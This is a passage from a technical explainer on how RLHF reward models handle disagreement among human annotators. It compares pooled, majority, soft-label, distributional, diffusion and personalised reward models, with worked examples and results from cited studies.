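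Deleting disputed pairs restores the certainty of Dempster's rule. When the evasive reply is compared with compliance, the second annotator always chooses the evasive reply and the first does so 1% of the time. The developer therefore deletes 99% of these comparisons, and in the rest both annotators choose the evasive reply. The same happens when the evasive reply is compared with refusal. The annotators always disagree between compliance and refusal, so all of those comparisons are deleted. The remaining data contain only unanimous choices of the evasive reply, to which both annotators gave a weight of 0.01.

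### What trained reward models do

These calculations assume a reward model that can fit every pair exactly. In practice, it has to estimate scores for new responses from their text. To test the effect of this, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct reward models on either majority labels or all labels, then evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average chance each model gave to the response it scored higher.

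| MultiPref pairs | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 |

Training on all labels made the model score all pairs less decisively, but hardly helped it distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. Both models scored ties less decisively. They therefore scored real disputes like agreement, although the theory of pooled labels predicts scores closer to indifference.

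The figure of 0.663 for diverging pairs isn't necessarily too high, because these pairs include three-to-one votes, for which 0.75 would be accurate, as well as even splits. The model's error is more obvious on agreed pairs, where an accurate figure would be much closer to 1. One likely reason is that the model scores each response separately, so two responses that differ greatly in length or format can receive very different scores whether or not people agree about that difference.

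Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap could identify pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.438. Two much larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400. On HelpSteer2, both smaller models scored just under 0.5. Sorting pairs by reward gap would therefore have been no better than chance at finding these disputes.

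*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that an aggregated reward can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. This is close to true of Zhang and colleagues' models, but it is too strong as a claim about what pooled training can represent, since unanimity would give a large reward gap and an even split would give a gap of zero.

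The choice of labels still affects later training. Fang and colleagues compared majority labels with vote shares, which have the same effect as pooled labels when every pair has the same number of votes. Neither was consistently more accurate. On the RewardBench test set, models trained on MultiPref scored higher with majority labels (75.9% against 71.7%), while models trained on HelpSteer3 scored higher with vote shares (79.4% against 77.7%). Majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.

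Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to improve a small language model's responses, which a stronger reward model graded. The two kinds of labels gave similar results with best-of-N. Under PPO, a common algorithm for training a policy, responses soon got worse with majority labels. This fits the calculations above, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, while PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores, which majority labels enlarge. But the grader also gives each response a single score, so the experiment can't show whether either policy served people with minority tastes.

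### Language-model judges also pick winners

The problem remains when developers replace annotators with a language model. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge pairs of responses, and its instructions, taken from a widely used benchmark, allowed it to declare a tie. The table shows how often it picked a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
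| Most annotators call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Annotators diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Annotators have significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On both datasets, the judge was about as likely to pick a winner when annotators firmly contradicted each other as when they agreed. Newer judges may behave differently, but a developer would need individual human votes to find out.

When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test with ambiguous requests, responses that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user to clarify.

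Such a judge can penalise a policy for handling disagreement sensibly. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 prompts from the WildBench benchmark that were likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favoured compliance. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them. These are small numbers, but a developer who selected models by this benchmark would favour one side of each dispute without having decided to.

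### Pooled training as a voting rule

The evasive reply came first because of a general property of pooled training. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. In their version, a response's Borda count is

the average, over all responses b, of the chance that a random annotator prefers it to b.

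The proof has two main steps:

1. At the best fit, no small change to a response's reward can reduce the loss. This requires the response's predicted average win rate to equal its actual one.
2. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. Its actual average win rate, and so its Borda count, must also be higher.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any score to any response. In the evasive-reply case, the evasive reply wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the other two responses, while compliance and refusal each win 49.75% of theirs.

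Borda count can reject a response that beats every other response head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C unanimously. A's average win rate is 60%, but B's is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%. Pooled training therefore gives B a reward about 0.30 higher than A's. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy then produces B about 95% of the time. Majority labels would put A first, because A wins both of its comparisons.

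Neither outcome is clearly wrong. B is everyone's first or second choice, whereas A is the last choice of two annotators. But developers who switch from majority to pooled labels may not realise they are also changing the voting rule.

The Borda result also depends on which responses the developer happens to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe two equally large groups with these rewards:

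| Response | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 9 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second ranks above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the same ranking. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, although they have the lowest average reward. A Bradley–Terry reward model would put them ahead by only 0.013, much like the evasive reply.

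Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10. The average effect is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so including it would help overall. But only 20% of users prefer it, so its reward is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out.

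If the minority gained only 1 point each, the average effect would be −0.6, but people who always choose what benefits them would cast the same votes. No method could distinguish the two situations from those votes alone. Shirali and colleagues show that this is also true for people who choose less consistently when the stakes are small, provided the data don't record who cast each vote.

Disagreement may come from the annotators' instructions as well as from the annotators themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the unsafe response higher in 3.7% of cases, and one trained only on the helpfulness judgments did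 so in 52.4%. A model trained on both did so in 25.1%. Its training data didn't show which instruction each annotator had followed, so it couldn't apply the harmlessness standard where that mattered most.

### What a single score can't express

Some patterns of votes don't fit any set of rewards. Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C as follows:

- first annotator: A, B, C
- second annotator: B, C, A
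- third annotator: C, A, B.

If two out of three annotators prefer response A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, no set of rewards can match the votes. A's reward would have to be log 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's, B's higher than C's by the same amount, and C's higher than A's by the same amount. These three differences would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the model predicts an even split on every pair despite the two-thirds majorities.

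Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the features that a reward model uses. A reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from it. If two responses have the same embedding, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the reward model's excess loss, compared with perfect predictions of the vote shares, is exactly

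embedding loss + agreement cost.

Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost comes from fitting the remaining differences with one score per response.

In the cycle above, suppose the embedding doesn't distinguish A from C. B beats C two-thirds of the time and A one-third, so it appears to win half its comparisons against the merged pair. This hides the cycle, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. An embedding that separates all three responses removes this loss but reveals the cycle, which raises the agreement cost to 0.057. The total is unchanged, and all three rewards are still equal.

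More generally, Dong and colleagues show that a richer embedding never increases their measure of lost information and never reduces a lower bound on the frequency of cycles. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, larger embeddings had lower embedding loss but higher agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

The intermediate optimum in that last result probably reflects imperfect fitting. If a larger embedding contains everything in a smaller one, a perfectly fitted score doesn't have to use the extra features, so the lowest achievable loss can't increase. The decomposition more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that better features can't make a single score represent a cycle.

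Dong and colleagues also considered repeated training, in which the policy's new responses become the next round's data. Their analysis does not guarantee that either source of error shrinks, and the process can settle only when all the responses the policy still produces have the same reward. This result assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it may not describe ordinary RLHF.

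A model that predicts the preference for each pair without scoring each response can represent the cycle. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that such a model may need more annotations, though. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately, whereas a reward model can use all nine comparisons involving a response to estimate its score. A pairwise model would still predict 0.5 for the torn, split and uninformed panels.

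## Reward models that predict a distribution of judgments

A panel can produce the same average vote whether its members are torn, divided or uninformed, so some researchers train reward models to predict how judgments vary around the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach in December 2023 as distributional preference learning. Their models predict a range of possible rewards for each response. A wide range is meant to signal hidden context, which is anything that influenced the annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as an instruction to reward harmlessness over helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not establish when such a model recovers the true distribution, and later designs differ mainly in how they deal with that question.

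### Soft labels

The simplest design changes only the training target. A soft label is the share of annotators who prefer response A, so a 3:2 vote becomes 0.6 instead of a win for A. The loss is then

−0.6 × log P − 0.4 × log(1 − P),

where P is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A. It is lowest at P = 0.6. As with pooled labels, a Bradley–Terry model shows the disagreement only as a smaller reward gap.

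Soft labels can also make different sets of votes indistinguishable before training starts. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response, so one vote for A and four ties give A a label of 0.6, the same as three votes for A and two for B.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the ordinary chosen and rejected labels but add a margin to the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), with m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2).

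Here σ is the logistic function and n is the number of votes. The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even one, so training pushes the rewards further apart when people agree. If a developer trains on individual votes, adding margins that match the vote split raises the fitted gap between rewards from 0.41 to 0.45 for a 60:40 split and from 2.2 to 2.9 for a 90:10 split.

Collecting several votes per pair would be expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model simulate ten votes for each pair. They then asked three people to estimate how ten people would divide on each of 150 pairs. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. But the reward model gets no information about why a vote is even, because the vote margin is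 0 both when two responses paraphrase each other and when two equal groups firmly prefer different responses.

### A mean and a variance

Distributional preference learning can represent the reward of each response as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An annotator's reward for a response is a random draw from its curve, and she prefers the response with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

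P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this kind of model in 1927. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it can explain a close vote either by similar means or by wide curves.

Votes alone can't fully determine which explanation is right. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If every mean and standard deviation is ten times larger, it gives Φ(10/√200), which is also 0.76. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number never changes a predicted preference. Adding the same number to every mean doesn't change one either, so collecting more votes can't distinguish between these versions.

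Comparisons do contain some information about spread. Suppose the scores people give responses A and B both have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 3 for B. Each response beats the other half the time. Against a third response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, A wins about 4% of the time and B wins about 26%. A developer could infer from these win rates that judgments of B vary more, but not how many points more on any fixed scale.

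The missing scale matters when the policy trains on the means. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a reward gap of 0.4 gives odds of about 55 to one for the better response. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted vote unchanged but raises the odds to about 3,000 to one.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang and colleagues address the problem with anchors, which are two extra yes-or-no labels for each response. One records whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold, which sorts responses into bad, middling and good. For thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of judgments above each threshold. Then

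σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1. The standard deviation is the gap between the thresholds divided by z₁ − z₂, which is 2/2 = 1, and the mean is 0. If the shares are 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two responses would tie in a direct comparison, but comparisons with the anchors show that people disagree more about the second.

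During training, the model minimises the soft-label loss plus a weighted loss for predicting the anchors. In simulations with known means and standard deviations, it recovered both. On real data, Fang and colleagues compared it with the same bell-curve model without anchors, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 78.4–82.1% for models trained on MultiPref, and from 78.7% to 79.9–83.8% for models trained on HelpSteer3. The ranges cover three sources of anchor labels.

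Improvements were smaller on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. After training on HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 60.3% to at most 63.0%. After training on MultiPref, a version with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels scored 59.3%.

The anchors in these experiments came from a reward model or a language-model judge, not from people. This probably explains part of the improvement, since the reward model that supplied one set of anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. But one anchored model reached 83.8% when its judge scored 81.7%, so copying the judge doesn't explain all of the improvement. A fairer test would have given the same extra labels to a Bradley–Terry model.

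The source of the anchors also affects what the standard deviation means. The formulas assume that the shares above each threshold come from varied judgments. A single judge puts each response in one category, so a wide curve may only mean that the category is hard to predict from the text. The researchers also discarded every pair with a tied vote, which removed the clearest cases of disagreement. To measure disagreement between people, a developer would need several annotators to rate each response as bad, middling or good.

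In the PPO experiment that compared majority and soft labels, policies trained with the anchored reward models performed well throughout, while those trained with the unanchored bell-curve model soon got worse. That model's arbitrary scale may have contributed to the decline, but policies declined similarly with the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, which doesn't have that scale problem.

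### Learning from the strength of a preference

Zhang and colleagues get more information about spread from human labels by using how strongly each annotator prefers a response. They train on every annotator's label and assume that the label depends on the difference between the two rewards:

- between −0.5 and 0.5: a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction: a slight preference
- 1.5 or more in either direction: a significant preference.

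The model predicts a bell curve for each response, and these cut-off points turn the curve for the difference between two responses into a probability for each label. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' labels. Because the cut-off points are fixed, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would change the predicted labels. The table shows two cases in which A and B have the same mean.

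| Standard deviation of the difference | Significant, A | Slight, A | Tie | Slight, B | Significant, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

Both rows give A half of the votes when ties count as half, but the second describes people with much firmer and opposite preferences.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2. It predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5, so the distribution isn't limited to a bell curve. They identified disputed responses using the probabilities it assigned to scores of 1 and 5.

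Like the Bradley–Terry models, these models had to find disputed pairs, which have significant preferences on both sides. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The bell-curve models gave a higher disagreement score when the means were close and the standard deviations were large.

| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
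|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Earlier bell-curve training | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' bell curve | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Categorical | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best distributional model on each dataset improved on the best Bradley–Terry model by about 0.16. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier training method ignores ties and preference strength. It detected some disputes but chose the preferred response much less accurately.

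Part of the improvement on MultiPref comes from the researchers' decision to treat a small reward gap in the Bradley–Terry models as a sign of disagreement. If they had flagged large gaps instead, the all-labels model's AUROC would have been 0.562, only 0.053 below the bell-curve model. The same change would have made little difference on HelpSteer2.

Even a model with an AUROC of 0.648 detects disputed pairs poorly. If the disagreement scores of disputed and agreed pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the agreed pairs would catch only about 23% of the disputed ones. A developer could use such a model to decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it would miss most disputes.

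### Generating the whole distribution

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps that give a response very different scores. Categorical models can have several peaks but limit scores to preset categories. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses diffusion, a method best known for generating images, to sample scores from a distribution of any shape.

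In training, a language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. The developers then mix the response's known score with random noise:

noisy score = √a × score + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a is near 1 for a slightly altered score and near 0 for almost pure noise. Many of the known scores came from AI models rather than people. A small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy score, the value of a and the numbers that represent the text. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different scores. If similar responses received mostly low or high scores in training, the samples can therefore form two groups. Wang and colleagues draw 32 samples for each response, which takes about 1.6 times as long as computing one ordinary reward.

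They compared these samples with HelpSteer2's repeated human ratings, which range from 0 to 4. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average number of rating points by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For every response, the simplest baseline predicted the dataset's overall distribution of ratings.

| Measure (lower is better) | Diffusion | Overall distribution |
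|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness, Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness, Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |

The diffusion model did better on helpfulness. On correctness, its predictions were closer to the human ratings when measured in rating points, but it did worse on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probability of each rating without considering how far apart the ratings are. A distance of 0.8 points is large on a scale with a four-point range, though even a perfect model couldn't reach zero because each response has only a few human ratings. The comparison included no bell-curve or categorical model that adapts its prediction to the response, so it doesn't show that diffusion describes human ratings better than those simpler models.

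Wang and colleagues also counted how often the samples fell into separate groups. For helpfulness, this happened for:

- 37.6% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point
- 55.5% of responses whose ratings differed by two points or more
- 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings.

The results for correctness were similar. Multiple peaks therefore become more common as human ratings polarise, but they are an unreliable sign of polarisation in any one case. About 43% of the responses had helpfulness ratings that differed by two points or more, and 24% had both low and high ratings. Together with the rates above, these shares imply that about 47% of the multi-peaked predictions were for responses on which people nearly agreed. Only about 34% were for polarised responses, compared with their 24% share of all responses.

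The peaks may also depend partly on the researchers' sampling settings, which they chose to rank responses as accurately as possible, not to match the spread of human ratings. More noise-removal steps normally make samples follow the learned distribution more closely, but raising the number from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 65.6% to 49.4%.

A policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 71.5 for one trained with ArmoRM, a reward model that used the same data. But the researchers averaged all the samples into one number before each policy update, which discarded any disagreement the samples had captured and gave the policy the same kind of signal as in ordinary RLHF. Some developers instead lower the reward when the predicted spread is wide.

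### What the peaks reveal about a panel

To see how much a predicted distribution can reveal about a panel, suppose many annotators score response A from 1 to 5. If the annotators are split, they form two equal camps, one that always gives A a 2 and another that always gives it a 4. If they are torn, each annotator gives it a 2 or a 4 depending on which of its qualities she has in mind. If they are uninformed, they mostly choose 3.

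| Panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| Split | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| Uninformed | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 3 | 1 |

A model that predicts only a mean and a variance gives the same output for all three panels. A categorical or diffusion model could distinguish the uninformed panel by its single peak. It couldn't tell torn annotators from split ones, because their scores have the same distribution, just as single votes made them indistinguishable. If the torn annotators weighed both sides and settled on 3, the variance of their scores would be 0, and even a model that predicts only a mean and a variance could tell them from the split panel. Whether a model can distinguish the panels therefore depends on how people use the scale as well as on what they believe.

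Predicting a separate distribution for each response also loses how each annotator scored one response relative to another. Suppose half of one panel gives A a 5 and B a 1, and the other half does the reverse, so the panel is firmly split. In a second panel, generous annotators give both responses a 5 and harsh ones give both a 1, so nobody prefers either response. In both panels, each response gets half 1s and half 5s. Independent draws from those distributions would tie half the time, although no annotator in the first panel scored the responses equally and every annotator in the second did.

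A developer could avoid this by jointly predicting the two scores that one annotator would give. Zhang and colleagues partly do this in training by assuming that the two rewards are more strongly correlated when more annotators call a pair a tie. But their correlation can't be negative, whereas in the split panel an annotator who gives one response a high score always gives the other a low one.

Pairwise votes can create peaks in the score distribution that don't reflect any annotator's opinion. To train a diffusion model on such votes, Wang and colleagues give the winner of each comparison an artificial score of 0.5 and the loser a score of −0.5. A response that wins half of its comparisons therefore has two equal peaks, whether the annotators were individually torn, split among themselves or uninformed.

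### Training on distributions or adjusting afterwards

A developer who has already trained a model on majority labels might only need to adjust its probabilities to match the spread of human judgments. The closest test, in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), used a classifier that rates the severity of cyberbullying rather than a reward model. Five annotators judged each Instagram comment, and the main study used 9,553 comments whose most common rating was mild, moderate or severe. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of these.

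The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. If 60% of annotators call a comment moderate and 40% call it severe, a model that is certain of "moderate" scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Even a perfect model would average about 0.069 on this dataset, because five annotators are a small sample of possible opinions.

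| Method | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Train on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Then divide the model's raw scores by one fitted number | 0.182 | 50% |
| Or apply a more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Or fit an adjustment with 12 parameters to the annotators' label shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Train on the label shares, then apply the same kind of adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

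Most of the improvement came from making an overconfident model less certain, which required no information about how annotators had split, and training on the label shares added little. The improvement barely showed in accuracy. Before adjustment, the models trained on majority labels and on label shares had similar scores on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts each severity level equally (0.685 and 0.696), but their Brier scores were 0.294 and 0.155.

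Bisharat and colleagues repeated the test on an irony dataset and an abuse dataset. Dividing by one number achieved 63% of the possible improvement on irony and 27% on abuse. Fitting an adjustment to the label shares didn't improve on this for either dataset, but training on the shares added four or five percentage points.

Although the classifier matched the label shares better on average, its uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUROC of only 0.54, and adjusting its probabilities barely helped. The researchers also left out the 15.5% of cyberbullying comments that had a tie for the most common severity label, which include some of the most evenly divided cases.

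The same limit applies to a Bradley–Terry reward model. Dividing every reward by 2 would make its predicted votes less extreme, but the pairs would stay in the same order from smallest to largest reward gap, so using the gaps to detect disputes would give the same AUROC. For the ideal policy, it would be equivalent to doubling the penalty weight β, which weakens optimisation equally for agreed and disputed pairs.

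The irony dataset also records each annotator's gender, and the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of the items. A model trained on label shares matched both groups' judgments slightly better than an adjusted majority-trained model did, improving the Brier score by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. But its predictions still fitted women's judgments less well than men's, and the difference stayed at about 0.04. The model produces one distribution for each item, so it can't match both groups when they judge the item differently.

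## Reward models that keep annotators or groups separate

A developer who knows who cast each vote can fit a separate reward to each annotator or group, instead of one distribution for everyone. In a split panel, one member's reward is then much higher for A than for B, and the other's is much higher for B. A torn annotator and an uninformed one both have nearly equal rewards for A and B, so separate rewards identify the split panel but don't distinguish between these two annotators.

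### Finding groups in the votes

An early method for language models came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They fit several reward models by expectation–maximisation, which repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose current reward model gives her votes the highest probability.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the votes of its members.

Annotators don't have to say which group they belong to, but the developer must choose the number of groups in advance, and each annotator must cast enough votes to reveal their preferences. Suppose one group chooses the shorter response 80% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time. A single vote per person would put 20% of people in the wrong group. Five votes each would reduce this to 6%, and 15 votes to 0.4%.

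Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, which followed written instructions about what to prefer. There were 30 annotators in each group, and after four rounds the algorithm had assigned all of them to the correct one. In another test, a single reward model trained on two equally large groups predicted 67% of one group's judgments and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority.

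Those two groups were real, but the algorithm can also find groups where none exist. Suppose every annotator is torn between short and long answers and casts five votes at random. About half will happen to choose short answers more often. Sorting annotators by their majority choice then creates two camps that appear to favour opposite lengths, each choosing its favoured length 69% of the time. With 50 votes per person, the figure falls to 56%. This is the reverse of false consensus, because individual indecision looks like disagreement between groups. A developer can detect the error by collecting new votes, which would divide about evenly in both camps.

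Using too few groups merges people with different tastes. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse this trade-off in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. With more groups, each group's reward model fits its members better but has fewer votes to learn from.

### Shared qualities and personal weights

A developer can avoid drawing groups by giving each person her own weights on a small set of shared functions:

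reward for person i = wᵢ₁ × v₁(response) + … + wᵢₖ × vₖ(response).

Everyone's votes help fit the functions v, and each person's votes determine her weights w. Suppose there are two functions, which measure brevity and warmth, though fitted functions need not match named qualities. If response A scored (2, 0) and B scored (0, 1), an annotator with weights of 1 and 0.5 would have a reward of 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and an 82% chance of choosing A. With weights of 0.5 and 1, both rewards would be 1, and she would be equally likely to choose either response.

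Sharing reward functions across people greatly reduces the data needed, because there are fewer weights to learn. For 1,000 people and a model that represents each response with 4,096 numbers, separate linear rewards would require about 4.1 million weights, while ten shared functions would require about 51,000.

Park and colleagues calculated how the error shrinks as votes accumulate. The error from the shared functions depends on the total number of votes, so recruiting more people reduces it. The error from a person's own weights depends only on how many votes she casts, and she must cast about four times as many to halve it. Park and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

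LoRe (Bose et al., 2025) fits the functions and weights together under the Bradley–Terry model. Freedman (2026) explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that a developer can then keep the functions fixed and learn only a new person's weights. Freedman cites related work in which ten comparisons were enough. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't directly represent someone who dislikes a quality that others like. Freedman removes this restriction.

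The shared functions must also cover everything that matters to people. If none of the original annotators cared whether an answer used simple words, the functions may not measure it. A later annotator who cares only about simple words would then seem to choose at random, as if she didn't know which answer was better, even though her preference is firm.

### Grouping judgments by the values behind them

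One person may judge a medical answer by its accuracy and a condolence message by its warmth. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, therefore usually group judgments instead of people. They sort them by the written reasons that annotators give or by an expert list of values, although they also test groups based on annotators' demographics. For preferences, their model predicts

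P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r(A, g) − r(B, g)) / u)),

where g is the value group and u is a temperature fitted to that group. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% preference for A at a temperature of 1 and 62% at a temperature of 2.

The aim is for predictions to be calibrated within each group, so that a response wins 70% of the comparisons in which the model gives it a 70% chance. Parappan and Henao tested this on an Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 comparisons, sorted into seven value classes. The calibration slope, which should equal 1, averaged 1.00 across the classes, compared with 1.13 for a model that ignored values, and it varied less between classes. Accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%.

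This method needs a reason, a value label or information about the annotator for each judgment, but it doesn't need repeated votes from the same person. The model also needs the value group when it makes a prediction. In the tests with written reasons, Parappan and Henao took the group from the reason given for each judgment, and that reason may partly reveal the judgment. A new response from the policy comes with no such reason, so the developer has to decide whose values to apply.

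After training on three groups drawn from written reasons, the model was well calibrated for the common classes in a standard list of ten human values, but not for the rare ones. Fewer than 0.1% of judgments belonged to the class "stimulation", too few to assess.

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated for each group and still hide a dispute if annotators are grouped by the wrong trait. Suppose beginners want simple explanations and experts want technical ones, but the developer groups annotators by age. If 60% of both young and old annotators prefer the simple explanation, a prediction of 60% is calibrated for each age group but doesn't show that beginners and experts disagree.

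### Merging the groups again

If users can say which group they belong to, the developer can give each group its own policy. If one policy must serve everyone, the developer still has to combine the groups' rewards, but can choose the rule for doing so explicitly. Pooled training sets that rule implicitly.

Suppose 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another. Response A has a reward of 1 for the larger group and −1 for the smaller, B has the reverse, and an evasive reply has −0.9 for both. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that includes the mean and the minimum:

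combined reward = (1/α) × log(average over people of e^(α × reward)).

At α = 0, the formula becomes the mean. As α falls, the rule gives more weight to whoever is worst off, until it becomes the minimum. As α rises, it approaches the maximum. The table compares these rules with three voting rules, assuming that each person votes according to their own rewards.

| Rule | A | B | Evasive reply | Ranked first |
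|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.90 | A |
| α = −1 | −0.27 | −0.58 | −0.90 | A |
| α = −10 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.90 | Evasive reply |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −0.90 | Evasive reply |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | −0.90 | A and B tie |
| Plurality (share of first choices) | 60% | 40% | 0% | A |
| Borda (average win rate) | 60% | 40% | 50% | A |
| Copeland (majority wins) | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |

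Taking the minimum reproduces Zadeh's outcome. Each group vetoes the other's favourite, just as each doctor ruled out the other's diagnosis, so the evasive reply wins even though both groups almost reject it. Group sizes make no difference, even at 99 to one. The result is also fragile, because the evasive reply would come last if each group gave the other's favourite −0.85 instead of −1.

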